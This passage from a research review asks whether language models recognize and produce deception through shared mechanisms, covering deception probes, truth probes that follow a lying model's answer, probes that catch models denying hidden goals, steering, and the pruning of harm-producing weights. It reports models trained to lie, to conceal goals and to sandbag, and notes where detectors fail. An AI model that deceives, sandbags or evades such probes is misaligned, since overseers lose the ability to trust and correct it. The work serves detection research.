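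The average of 0.797 is somewhat inflated, because the best of 16 probes will score well partly by luck. To check this, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each collection and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also created a test set for each kind of deception, and the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16, compared with an expected 3 if matching made no difference. So matching the probe to the kind of deception helps, but not in every case.

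Many of the 16 probes overlapped in what they detected, though. Those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, false alarms, tricks and white lies gave nearly the same scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. The deception probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeiting.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, counted the directions in a model's activations that carry information about deception. They trained a probe, removed its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. The count measures how widely the information is spread, but not how many kinds of deception the model distinguishes, since many of the directions could carry the same information. The models were also asked to argue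 for wrong answers, and Boxo and colleagues doubt that this captures true deception.

A probe trained on one scenario can pick up details of that scenario as well as a general signal. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets of lies about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then broke the activations down into the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most, and searched for those that worked best on each new dataset.

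A probe still trained on role-play data, but using only 8 to 15 of these directions, scored 0.929 on the harder insider-trading collection and 0.832 on sandbagging. The original probe had relied most on other directions, which seemed to encode surface features of the role-play. The 8 to 15 directions were chosen using labelled examples from the new collections, so these scores are upper limits. When a language model instead chose the directions from descriptions of what they encoded, without seeing the new data, the probe scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging.

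These results make it harder to compare reading with writing. A probe trained on lies that a model reads may fail on lies that the model tells even if the two share a signal, because the probe may have relied on details of the training texts instead. The probe could also fail because the two sets contain different kinds of deception, such as evasion and bluffing. A fair test would use the same kind of deception in both cases, and would check that the probe works across scenarios before testing whether it transfers from reading to writing.

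### When a truth probe follows the answer

Some probes are meant to detect what a model represents as true, rather than deception itself. If they work, an answer that contradicts what the model represents as true is probably a lie. Researchers often fit these probes on honest answers and apply them to dishonest ones, and Jayabahu shows why this can fail.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell the value to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. If the secret value is 1, the labels are:

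| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so fitting a probe for either one on these trials gives the same w and b. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

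Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally trials alone had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials and an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. But a new probe fitted on ally and rival trials together recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations, so the information was still there while the model was lying.

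Even the probe fitted only on allies predicted the truth from earlier layers, and predicted the prescribed answer only from later ones. One would expect this if the model first represents the facts and then prepares its reply.

The model could have kept a copy of the secret value from the prompt without using it, so Jayabahu also tested a version in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The truth was unreadable through layer 16 and perfectly readable by layer 24, so the probe wasn't just finding a word from the prompt. But in this version the model lied to rivals only some of the time. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples, which may have helped it.

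Good results on honest answers don't rule out this mistake. On one version of the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted on that version and a probe carried over from another version both classified the ally trials perfectly. On the rival trials, the fitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth, while the carried-over probe had 0.986.

Natarajan and colleagues found a similar confusion in a MASK scenario where the model speaks for Boeing under instructions to protect the company's reputation. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the AUROC of 0.374 on MASK, but a score that low doesn't prove that the activations have lost information about the truth.

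Probes for recognizing manipulation face the same problem. Suppose a researcher trains one on messages that a model labels correctly. The model is then about to answer "yes" exactly when a message is manipulative, so the probe could be detecting either the model's judgement or its next word. The researcher could separate the two by varying which answer means "manipulative" from message to message, and by including messages that the model mislabels because it was told to.

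### The same denial, true for one model and false for another

The cleanest test keeps the text the same and changes only whether it is a lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used versions of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked two of these models about the same goal, which only one of them had. Both denied having it, so the denial was a lie from one model and true from the other.

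After the researchers removed the models' reasoning, the transcripts of lies and honest denials had the same structure, and someone who had only the transcripts could do no better than guess which were lies. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

This probe was a small neural network that read several layers and many tokens at once. It was trained on conversations in which the context showed whether the last reply was false, so it had not learned from lies about hidden goals.

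The topic and wording are the same for both models, so they can't explain the result. However, the models have different weights, and a probe could give one of them higher scores whatever that model says. A second comparison avoids this problem by asking the same model about its own goal and about goals it doesn't have, although the questions then differ. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the others. Together, the two comparisons make it likely that the probe detects something about what the model has learned of its own goals.

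The score of 0.63 came from a model trained to do badly at maths on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal when someone simply asks about it. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Another model promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to free users. The probe detected its denials to business customers almost perfectly (0.997) and flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The model behaved like the original with free users, so it may not have represented the goal as its own there.

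These explanations are plausible, but it would be easy to explain away every missed lie by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Did you lie?* (2026), which supplied seven of the eight models, also presents evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The high scores are easier to interpret than the low ones, because a probe probably couldn't separate identical denials so well unless the models represented some difference between them.

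Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a method that needs no probe. After each denial, they asked the model, "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908. A model can therefore answer that it told the truth and still assign a slightly higher probability to a confession when it has lied than when it hasn't. Having lied affects the model's answers about the lie, so production and recognition share information in this case.

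When a model recognizes its own lie, it already holds the belief that the lie contradicts. To recognize someone else's lie, it has to work out from the text what the speaker believes, which might not involve the same signal.

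## If a model represents manipulation, does that representation control what it writes?

A probe can detect manipulation using any direction that separates manipulative messages from honest ones, even one that later layers ignore, but steering only works with a direction that changes the output. If steering with the probe's direction makes the model write manipulative messages, recognition and production probably share a mechanism. If it doesn't, the mechanisms may be separate, or the probe may have found a poor direction for steering.

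Researchers often compare a detecting direction w with a steering direction v by the angle between them. A probe's score is w·h + b, so replacing h with h + αv gives

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v).

The score changes by α(w·v). When w and v both have length one, w·v is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With a cosine of 0.03, a push of length 10 along v changes the score by 0.3, while an equally long push along w changes it by 10. A researcher could therefore steer a model into writing false deadlines while a probe for manipulation at the same layer barely reacts. (Probes at later layers might react more, because those layers process the altered activations.)

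### A large angle can come from noise

Suppose an activation list has only two numbers. Among manipulative messages the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, with no correlation between them, and the same is true among honest messages. On average, manipulative messages are higher by 1 on the first number and by 0.1 on the second, so the mean difference is (1, 0.1). If both groups follow normal distributions, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance:

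w = (1/100, 0.1/1) = (0.01, 0.1).

The classifier gives the first number little weight because it is so noisy. The cosine between w and the mean difference is 0.02/0.101 ≈ 0.2, an angle of about 79 degrees.

Someone who saw only the angle might conclude that the model detects manipulation in one place and produces it in another. But both directions describe the same two groups of messages. The mean difference is how the groups differ, and w is the best way to tell them apart. Adding the mean difference to an average honest message turns it into an average manipulative one, and moves the classifier's score by the whole gap between the groups. So a small cosine doesn't always mean a small effect on detection, because the gap between the groups' scores may be small too. (These two groups overlap almost completely. With differences 20 times as large, the angle would be the same and the classifier's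 AUROC would be 0.98.)

Real models show the same pattern. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a series of directions running from a classifier of this kind to the mean difference, and tested each one for detection and steering in three models. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was.

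Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found the same split for deception in Llama 3.1 8B. Logistic regression detected deception best, while the mean difference steered it best. The result was the reverse for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, so this isn't a general rule. They also measured whether steering changed the model's perception of a behaviour and whether it brought about the behaviour, and the two measures could disagree outright. Steering may therefore change what a model recognizes without changing what it produces.

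The directions a probe can use to detect a concept seem to overlap at least partly with the directions that affect output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tested probes restricted to the directions with the most influence on later layers. Their median accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, and they were much better for steering. The ordinary probes had evidently also picked up some directions with little influence.

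### Output format, fictional capitals and climate questions

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found one behaviour that a single direction can both detect and control. When asked for JSON data, Gemma 2 2B always wraps it in a code block that starts with a row of backticks. The researchers subtracted the output weights that make the backticks more probable from those that make an opening brace more probable. The resulting direction separated wrapped replies from clean ones, and adding it during generation removed the wrapping every time. None of 100 random directions did so.

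This is a very favourable case, because the choice of format depends on one token and the researchers built the direction from that token's weights. A direction computed from the average activations for the two formats was nearly perpendicular to it. The alignment is perfect because the same vector was used in both roles, so it doesn't show that two independent methods agree.

The same model made up answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" about 70% of the time, even though probes separated fictional places from real ones with an AUROC of 1.0. The cosine between a direction that detects fictional places and one that makes the model refuse was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Another detection direction, computed from average activations, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

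The two detecting directions were also nearly perpendicular (a cosine of 0.11), although both separated fictional from real almost perfectly. Steering along one cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%, while steering along the other increased them. So there is no single "detecting direction" whose angle could show whether detection controls behaviour. Galeone and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and warn that the cosine does not predict how easily a behaviour can be steered.

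Their word lists could have produced the small positive cosine, though they treat it as meaningful because it lay between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models they compared. They built the detecting direction from words that begin cautious and confident answers, and the refusing direction from words that begin refusals and compliant answers. "I" counts positively in both directions, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. If the output weights of different words were perpendicular and equally long, these three shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

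Galeone and colleagues also turned the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the refusing one. On new questions about plausible but fictional things, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora, refusals rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. But in a smaller test with the same strength of push, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave refusal rates of 80% to 90%, so the rotation may have contributed little.

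A small version of Llama 3.2 had a similar cosine, 0.20, and refused every question about a fictional place. It answered questions about real places, so information about which places are fictional must somehow affect its output, even if these directions don't capture it. Galeone and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call the contrast with Gemma a double dissociation and conclude that detecting and acting are separate faculties.

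The directions for detecting a value in a question and for steering an answer to emphasize that value were even less aligned. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) studied 1,255 questions about climate change and four groups of values, such as social justice and obligations to future generations. They trained probes to detect whether a question involved each value. To get steering directions, they compared the model's activations when it was told to adopt a persona that cares about the value with its activations under a neutral prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean absolute cosine between the probe and steering directions was 0.025 to 0.037, depending on the layer, compared with 0.012 for random vectors.

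Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the probe directions do affect what a model writes, although they call these directions "causally inert". In a smaller Llama model, they steered answers towards one value at a time and had another model judge whether the emphasis on that value had increased more than the emphasis on the others. The net effect was 5.8 percentage points for the probe directions and 5.9 for the persona directions. The persona effect rose to 14.0 points only after they corrected for overlap between the persona directions for different values. The probes and personas also measured different things, because a question can involve social justice without its answer emphasizing it. This difference probably accounts for some of the angle between the probe and persona directions.

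### Steering deception, errors and empathy

Attempts to steer deception have had mixed results. In *Rift*, steering along a direction that separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93 did not make Qwen2.5 1.5B lie coherently. Subtracting the direction from a lying model's activations did not restore the true answer in any of eight cases. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tested whether steering along a deception probe's direction changed how often a model disclosed a hidden fact. Steering one way changed disclosure by 2 percentage points and the other way by 9, while two random directions changed it by up to 6. With only 27 scenarios, the 95% intervals for the probe's direction extended to changes of 15 and 22 points, so a moderate effect is still possible. These failures resemble those of the SAE features that could not stop models from lying in social deduction games.

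How well a direction works for reducing deception seems to depend on which tokens it is computed from. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a judge gave replies in a test of deceptive omission an average deception score of 49.7. Pushing against a direction computed from the last token of the prompt, before the reply began, lowered the score to 14.0 and left the replies coherent. An equally strong push against a direction computed from the tokens of deceptive replies gave a score of 55.2 and less coherent text, although a weaker push lowered the score to 37.4. Both directions came from deception the model had not been asked to produce. One possible explanation is that activations just before a reply are more informative about what the model is about to do, while those during the reply also reflect what deceptive text looks like.

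Steering failed most completely in a study of hallucination. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, probed seven models for signs that the model was about to answer a trivia question wrongly, then steered along the direction they found. They tried six strengths in each model and corrected no errors. But the probes were weak, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and the researchers changed the activations at only one layer and one token. Correcting an error is also a harder test than changing a tendency, because steering towards truthfulness can't supply a fact the model never learned.

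Steering can change whether a model answers. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on questions the models had answered wrongly. Models became 18 to 44 percentage points more likely to say they didn't know if their wrong answers had varied between tries, but only 2 to 5 points more likely if they had kept giving the same wrong answer. Steering rarely produced the right answer, even for questions where the model had given it on another try.

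Still, directions linked to correctness can sometimes help control a model's answers. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), switching from the strongest negative push to the strongest positive push along a learned correctness direction shifted Qwen2 7B's results on 617 questions by 9.1 percentage points. A random direction shifted them by 0.8 points the other way. Because this compares two opposite pushes, some of the effect may come from one of them making the answers worse.

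A good detector of empathy also worked well for steering. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) defines empathy as willingness to give up progress on a task to help someone, for example by interrupting a coin-collecting game to protect a person from harassment. In three models, directions computed from mean differences detected empathic text with AUROCs of 0.996 to 1.0. Adding or subtracting the same directions changed behaviour as intended in 65.3% of tests in Qwen2.5 7B and 61.7% in Phi-3. A version of Llama without safety training became more empathic in 94.4% of tests, but steering it away from empathy produced empty replies and fragments of code. The experiments were small, with only 15 pairs of texts to test detection, but they show that one direction can both detect and steer a fairly complex social behaviour. Cadile's mean-difference directions are also the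 kind that Sadeghi and Becker found better for steering.

### Toxic words in GPT-2

Some earlier evidence, about toxic text rather than manipulation, pointed towards a shared mechanism. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on the last layer of GPT-2 that recognized toxic online comments with 94% accuracy. They then used the probe's direction to search the network's weights for the parts that produce toxic words.

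Each layer of GPT-2 contains thousands of pairs of vectors, which we can call k and u. The layer compares the activations h with every k and adds the matching u vectors to h:

change in h = m₁u₁ + m₂u₂ + m₃u₃ + …, where m = σ(h·k) for each pair.

The function σ makes m large when h matches k and close to zero otherwise. Each u makes some words more probable and others less. Lee and colleagues found that many of the u vectors most closely aligned with the probe promoted swear words and insults. They had thus used a direction learned from reading toxic comments to find weights that help to write such comments.

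Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score of GPT-2's text, as measured by an automated tool, from 0.453 to 0.245. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The direction the probe used to recognize toxic text therefore also helped cause GPT-2 to produce it.

Recognition and production may share little more than vocabulary, though. The last layer's activations feed directly into the choice of the next word, and the words most closely aligned with the probe were obscenities. A probe for toxic comments could succeed by finding the direction for swear words. Subtracting that direction would make swearing less likely, but a false deadline isn't marked by particular words in the same way.

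Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to prefer non-toxic text, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They had generated the toxic ones with the same probe, so the training was well suited to avoiding what the probe detects. Average toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed, including the u vectors that promote toxic words. Small changes throughout the network had shifted the activations so that they no longer matched the corresponding k vectors, which kept m low. The toxic weights remained, and the researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating them. Preference training had changed this model's propensity much more than its capability. Pruning the responsible weights would be a more direct way to remove the capability.

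### Recognizing harm and refusing to help

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for recognizing that a request is harmful and for refusing it. Researchers had long assumed that these were the same direction. The experiments used harmful instructions in general, so they provide only indirect evidence about manipulation.

The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes markers that follow the instruction. They were most interested in the model's mistakes. When the model went on to accept a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they resembled those for other accepted requests, most of which were harmless. When the model wrongly refused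 a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the first point and those for other refused requests at the second. The activations therefore reflected whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, and whether the model was about to refuse it at the end of the prompt.

Pushing along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two by refusals alone. After each harmless request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Pushing along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

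This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, since a push towards refusing should not produce "Certainly". It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers explained that the refusal direction mostly encodes signals for producing refusal words. "No" is such a word, so the push may have favoured it regardless of the model's judgement. Swapping the meanings of "Certainly" and "No" would help to distinguish an unchanged judgement from a push towards the word "No".

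Some jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safety training, weaken the refusal signal without removing the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and tested it on harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's refusals through persuasion. It correctly classified 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model made to filter harmful text. Qwen2 had often represented a request as harmful and complied anyway. *HARC* (2026) addresses this with training that ties the two signals together.

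These results show that recognizing harm is separable from refusing to help, but not that it is separable from the ability to write something harmful. Pushing along the harmfulness direction causes refusals, so a representation involved in recognition can affect what a model writes. But it affects the decision to help, and the skill needed to write a convincing scam could depend on other parts of the model.

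Refusal also has more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to answer incomplete questions and to do things the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering the model along any of the 11 made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. For example, one made the model stress that it isn't human, while others led to moral objections or short expressions of confusion.

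The directions for different kinds of refusal shared a core of sparse autoencoder features, along with others specific to a topic or style, which may explain why the directions had similar effects. So directions around 60 degrees apart can partly belong to one mechanism, as in the two-number example, though here the cause is shared components and not noise.

Removing directions showed differences that adding them did not. In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions turned at most 14% of refusals into answers, while removing a single direction that Joad and colleagues computed from all 11 kinds together turned 81%. Adding directions could hide similar differences in manipulation, where pressure, guilt trips and false deadlines might have different directions that all make a model more manipulative.

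### Reading a text and answering about it

Zhao and colleagues found a difference between what a model represents while reading a request and what it represents just before replying. *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing* (Waldis, Choshen and colleagues, May 2026) looked for a similar difference in five yes-or-no tasks, none of which involved manipulation. Models from three families judged, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical, contained a stereotype or made sense.

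The researchers trained probes to predict the correct judgement from either the tokens of the text being evaluated (the input) or the tokens of the model's answer (the output). They also varied the prompt, putting the instruction before or after the text or replacing it with four examples. Across these prompts, accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points for the input probes and ±2.2 points for the output probes. The input probes' accuracy was barely related to how well the model answered (a rank correlation of −0.15), while the output probes' accuracy tended to be higher when the model answered better (0.62).

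When the instruction comes after the text, the model processes the text before it reaches the question. The probes could still read the judgement from the input tokens about as well as when the instruction came first. A model may therefore represent whether a sentence is grammatical without being asked, and it could do the same for whether a message is manipulative.

The link between output tokens and behaviour is less informative than it looks because the output tokens include the answer itself. A probe that detects "yes" and "no" will be right whenever the model is right. Waldis and colleagues found that the output probes matched the model's answers best in the early layers, as expected if the probes were detecting the answer word.

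The interventions provide causal evidence. When the researchers blocked the model from using the instruction while it processed the text, its accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points. When they blocked it from using the instruction anywhere, its accuracy fell by 58 points, but the input probes' accuracy fell by 0.8 points. The judgement was still readable from the activations when the model could no longer give it correctly.

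The answer format partly explains that second result. With the instruction first, accuracy had been about 66%, so it must have fallen to around 8%, far below the 50% expected from random "yes" or "no" answers. The model must have mostly stopped answering in the required form, which is unsurprising when it can't use the instruction to answer that way. The experiment shows that a model can represent a judgement without expressing it, but not that reading and writing use separate mechanisms.

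Both measurements also concern recognition, since the models only labelled texts. The equivalent for manipulation would be a model whose activations represent the false deadline in the sofa message but which tells the customer that nothing is wrong. To test production, researchers would have to change those activations and see whether the model's own sales messages became more or less manipulative.

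## Can production be removed while recognition stays?

Preference training left GPT-2's toxic weights in place. Orgad, Wei and colleagues instead deleted weights that help newer models write harmful text, then tested what the models could still recognize (*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, 2026). This is the most thorough experiment of its kind, but it used harmful requests in general, such as those for malware or hate speech, and only some of these involve manipulation.

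### How the method chooses weights

The method scores every weight by how much it helps the model write harmful responses. For a harmful request and a harmful response to it, the loss is

L = −ln p(response | request),

which is low when the model finds the response probable. The score of a weight W is

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W,

where ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as W increases. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(W). If W is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, the score is −0.1. Deleting this weight would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the response about 10% less probable, so the weight helps to produce it. A weight with a positive score makes the response less probable. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign because a ranking by size alone would mix the two kinds.

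They averaged the scores over 412 harmful requests, using responses from a version of each model whose safeguards they had bypassed. They also scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions, ignoring the sign because a weight with a large effect on ordinary tasks in either direction is worth keeping. They then took the weights that helped harmful responses most, excluded those that ranked high for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

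This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the initial list contained the 0.004% of weights that matter most for harmful responses. By these figures, at least three-quarters of the list dropped out because ordinary tasks needed those weights too, and the method deleted only the rest. Orgad and colleagues say that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful responses but not sufficient, since a model that kept only these weights would not work at all.

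### What the models could still do

After the deletion, the researchers tested whether the models could still write harmful responses, refuse harmful requests, explain why a request is harmful, and detect harmful requests by answering "yes" or "no". They bypassed the models' safeguards to measure production. An automated classifier scored the responses from 0 to 1, with high scores for those that complied and gave specific, relevant information.

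They also used the method to delete the weights for each of the other abilities. The main results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B were:

| Model and weights deleted | Harmfulness of responses | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Quality of explanations (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.55 | 99% | 2% | 4.6 |
| Llama, production | 0.04 | 100% | 32% | 4.2 |
| Llama, explanation | 0.03 | 17% | 12% | 1.2 |
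| Llama, refusal | 0.78 | 99% | 63% | 3.8 |
| Qwen, none | 0.17 | 99% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Qwen, production | 0.00 | 90% | 8% | 3.9 |
| Qwen, detection | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 4.5 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.64 | 18% | 12% | 2.4 |

Deleting the production weights nearly eliminated Llama's harmful responses, and the model still flagged every harmful request. But it also flagged 32% of harmless requests, up from 2%. It may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or just more inclined to flag any request. These figures can't separate the two explanations, because the model was already flagging almost every harmful request before the deletion.

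Qwen refused to answer 91% of the detection questions until the researchers bypassed its refusals. It then flagged 90% of harmful requests and gave no clear answer on the rest. Both models also refused nearly every request to explain why something is harmful, but they could do it fairly well once the researchers bypassed the refusals. The deletion therefore left most of the models' recognition intact but made it harder to use.

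The detection questions were also easy. Both intact models got at least 98% right, so moderate damage to recognition might not show. The models also judged requests, not responses. People who ask for malware usually say so, but manipulative messages are seldom openly manipulative.

Production did not disappear completely either. On a separate set of requests and under a stronger bypass, the pruned Llama still scored 0.35, compared with 0.67 for the intact model. A larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.46 after pruning. Under another kind of bypass, the pruned Llama sometimes scored slightly higher than the intact one.

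### Can recognition be removed instead?

Deleting the detection weights made Qwen answer "no" to almost every question. The model may have lost the ability to recognize harmful requests, or it may only have become biased toward "no", which the method itself could have caused. Orgad and colleagues describe the prompts for this test as harmful requests, for which the right answer is "yes". If they chose the weights using only such prompts, they would have selected weights that make "yes" more likely, whatever the model's judgement. Asking instead whether each request is safe would help settle this.

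A habit of saying "no" might also explain why Qwen's average on six reasoning benchmarks fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Two of the six require a yes-or-no or true-or-false answer, and a fall of 0.40 on each of these would lower the average by 0.13. Qwen's explanations remained good, but the prompt labeled the request as harmful, so the model could explain the harm without detecting it.

Even if this deletion removed recognition, it didn't clearly leave production intact, because the harmfulness score fell from 0.17 to 0.07. In Llama, deleting weights never removed detection selectively, because detection, factual accuracy and coherence collapsed together as more weights were deleted.

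Orgad and colleagues claim a double dissociation only between production and refusal. Models without the production weights still refused, and models without the refusal weights still wrote harmful responses. Refusal depended on a narrow band of layers, while the production weights were spread across at least half the network. But refusing a request is a different ability from recognizing that it is harmful, as Zhao and colleagues' finding of separate directions for the two also suggests.

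The refusal results hint at a double dissociation between production and recognition, since deleting the production weights removed production but left most of recognition, while deleting the refusal weights removed most of recognition but left production. Without its refusal weights, Qwen wrote harmful responses but flagged 18% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones, so it hardly told them apart. Its detection score in d′, the measure used for human lie detectors, was about 0.3, compared with 2.7 after the production weights were deleted. Its explanations were often coherent but wrong. For example, it said that a request for help with pirating software was harmful because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates.

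This comparison has several weaknesses. The figures for the refusal deletion come from an older method that removed about 2,600 times as many weights as Orgad and colleagues' own method. The share of requests flagged also varied by 8 to 10 percentage points between runs. When Orgad and colleagues deleted refusal weights with their own method, Qwen flagged 63% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, so it could still tell them apart. Llama kept much of this ability even after the larger deletion.

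Results from Llama provide some evidence against separability. Deleting the weights for explanations also ruined production and detection, and made the model's writing about harmful subjects incoherent, but barely changed its factual accuracy on trivia questions. Some weights in Llama therefore seem to support several harm-related abilities at once.

The sets of weights for the four abilities hardly overlapped. Orgad and colleagues divided the number of weights two sets share by the number in at least one of them, and the result was always below 0.033. For two sets of 50,000 weights, 0.033 would mean about 3,200 shared weights, or only about 6% of each set, but two random sets of that size from an 8-billion-weight model would typically share none. Small overlap is weak evidence that two abilities work separately, since deleting Llama's explanation weights ruined production even though the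 two sets were largely distinct.

### Would deleting other weights do the same?

Deleting random weights that matched the originals in number and size in each part of the network didn't change harmfulness or general ability, so the effect doesn't come just from deleting that many weights. Deleting the next weights in the ranking did reduce harmfulness, but by less, especially in the Qwen models and under stronger bypasses.

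They then used the same method on factual knowledge, scoring the weights on trivia questions. This time the models' harmfulness fell roughly in proportion to their trivia accuracy, so they couldn't separate the two abilities. The method therefore doesn't isolate every ability it targets. However, harmful instructions are full of facts, so a model that has lost factual knowledge should also write worse instructions. Another kind of writing, such as complaint letters or poems, would be a better comparison. If the method could remove the ability to write those just as selectively, harmful responses would not be a special case.

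Deleting weights found with one type of harmful request also made models worse at producing other types of harm. For example, deleting those found with malware requests made models worse at writing hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had removed requests that belonged to both the type used to find the weights and the type used for testing. The title of an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, called the mechanism "unified". The revised title describes it only as shared across different types of harm, which is closer to what the experiments show.

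### Separability as a product of alignment training

Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers want, including by refusing harmful requests. It also seems to make production easier to remove. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B without this training, the researchers could reduce harmfulness by at most 47.5% before factual accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points. In the aligned version, they could reduce harmfulness by 92.2%.

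OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, shows the change step by step. The figures are the largest reductions in harmfulness that cost at most 10 points of factual accuracy:

| Last completed stage | Weaker bypass | Stronger bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | – |
| Mid-training | 55% | – |
| Training on long texts | 78% | – |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
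| Preference training | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

Under the stronger bypass, which prevents most refusals, the deletion reduced harmfulness scores by only 39% after fine-tuning on example answers, but by 94% after preference training. These percentages are comparable because the three models started from similar scores under this bypass (0.60 to 0.64). Under the weaker bypass, production seems largely separable even after fine-tuning on example answers, but much of the reduction there came from refusals, which rose from 46% to 96% of responses after the deletion.

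Orgad and colleagues conclude that training first teaches the model to refuse and then, perhaps during preference training, concentrates the production of harmful responses in fewer weights. Results from Mistral 7B support this account. The model had been trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, and the largest reduction under the stronger bypass was 40%. The evidence is only correlational, because later checkpoints have also had more training of every other kind, and Orgad and colleagues say that identifying the cause would require a controlled training experiment. Model size also matters, since among Qwen models production was inseparable from general ability at 1.5 billion weights and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

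If this account is right, the separation develops for the things that developers train models to refuse, and isn't a natural feature of how language models store abilities.

### What comes back and what else is lost

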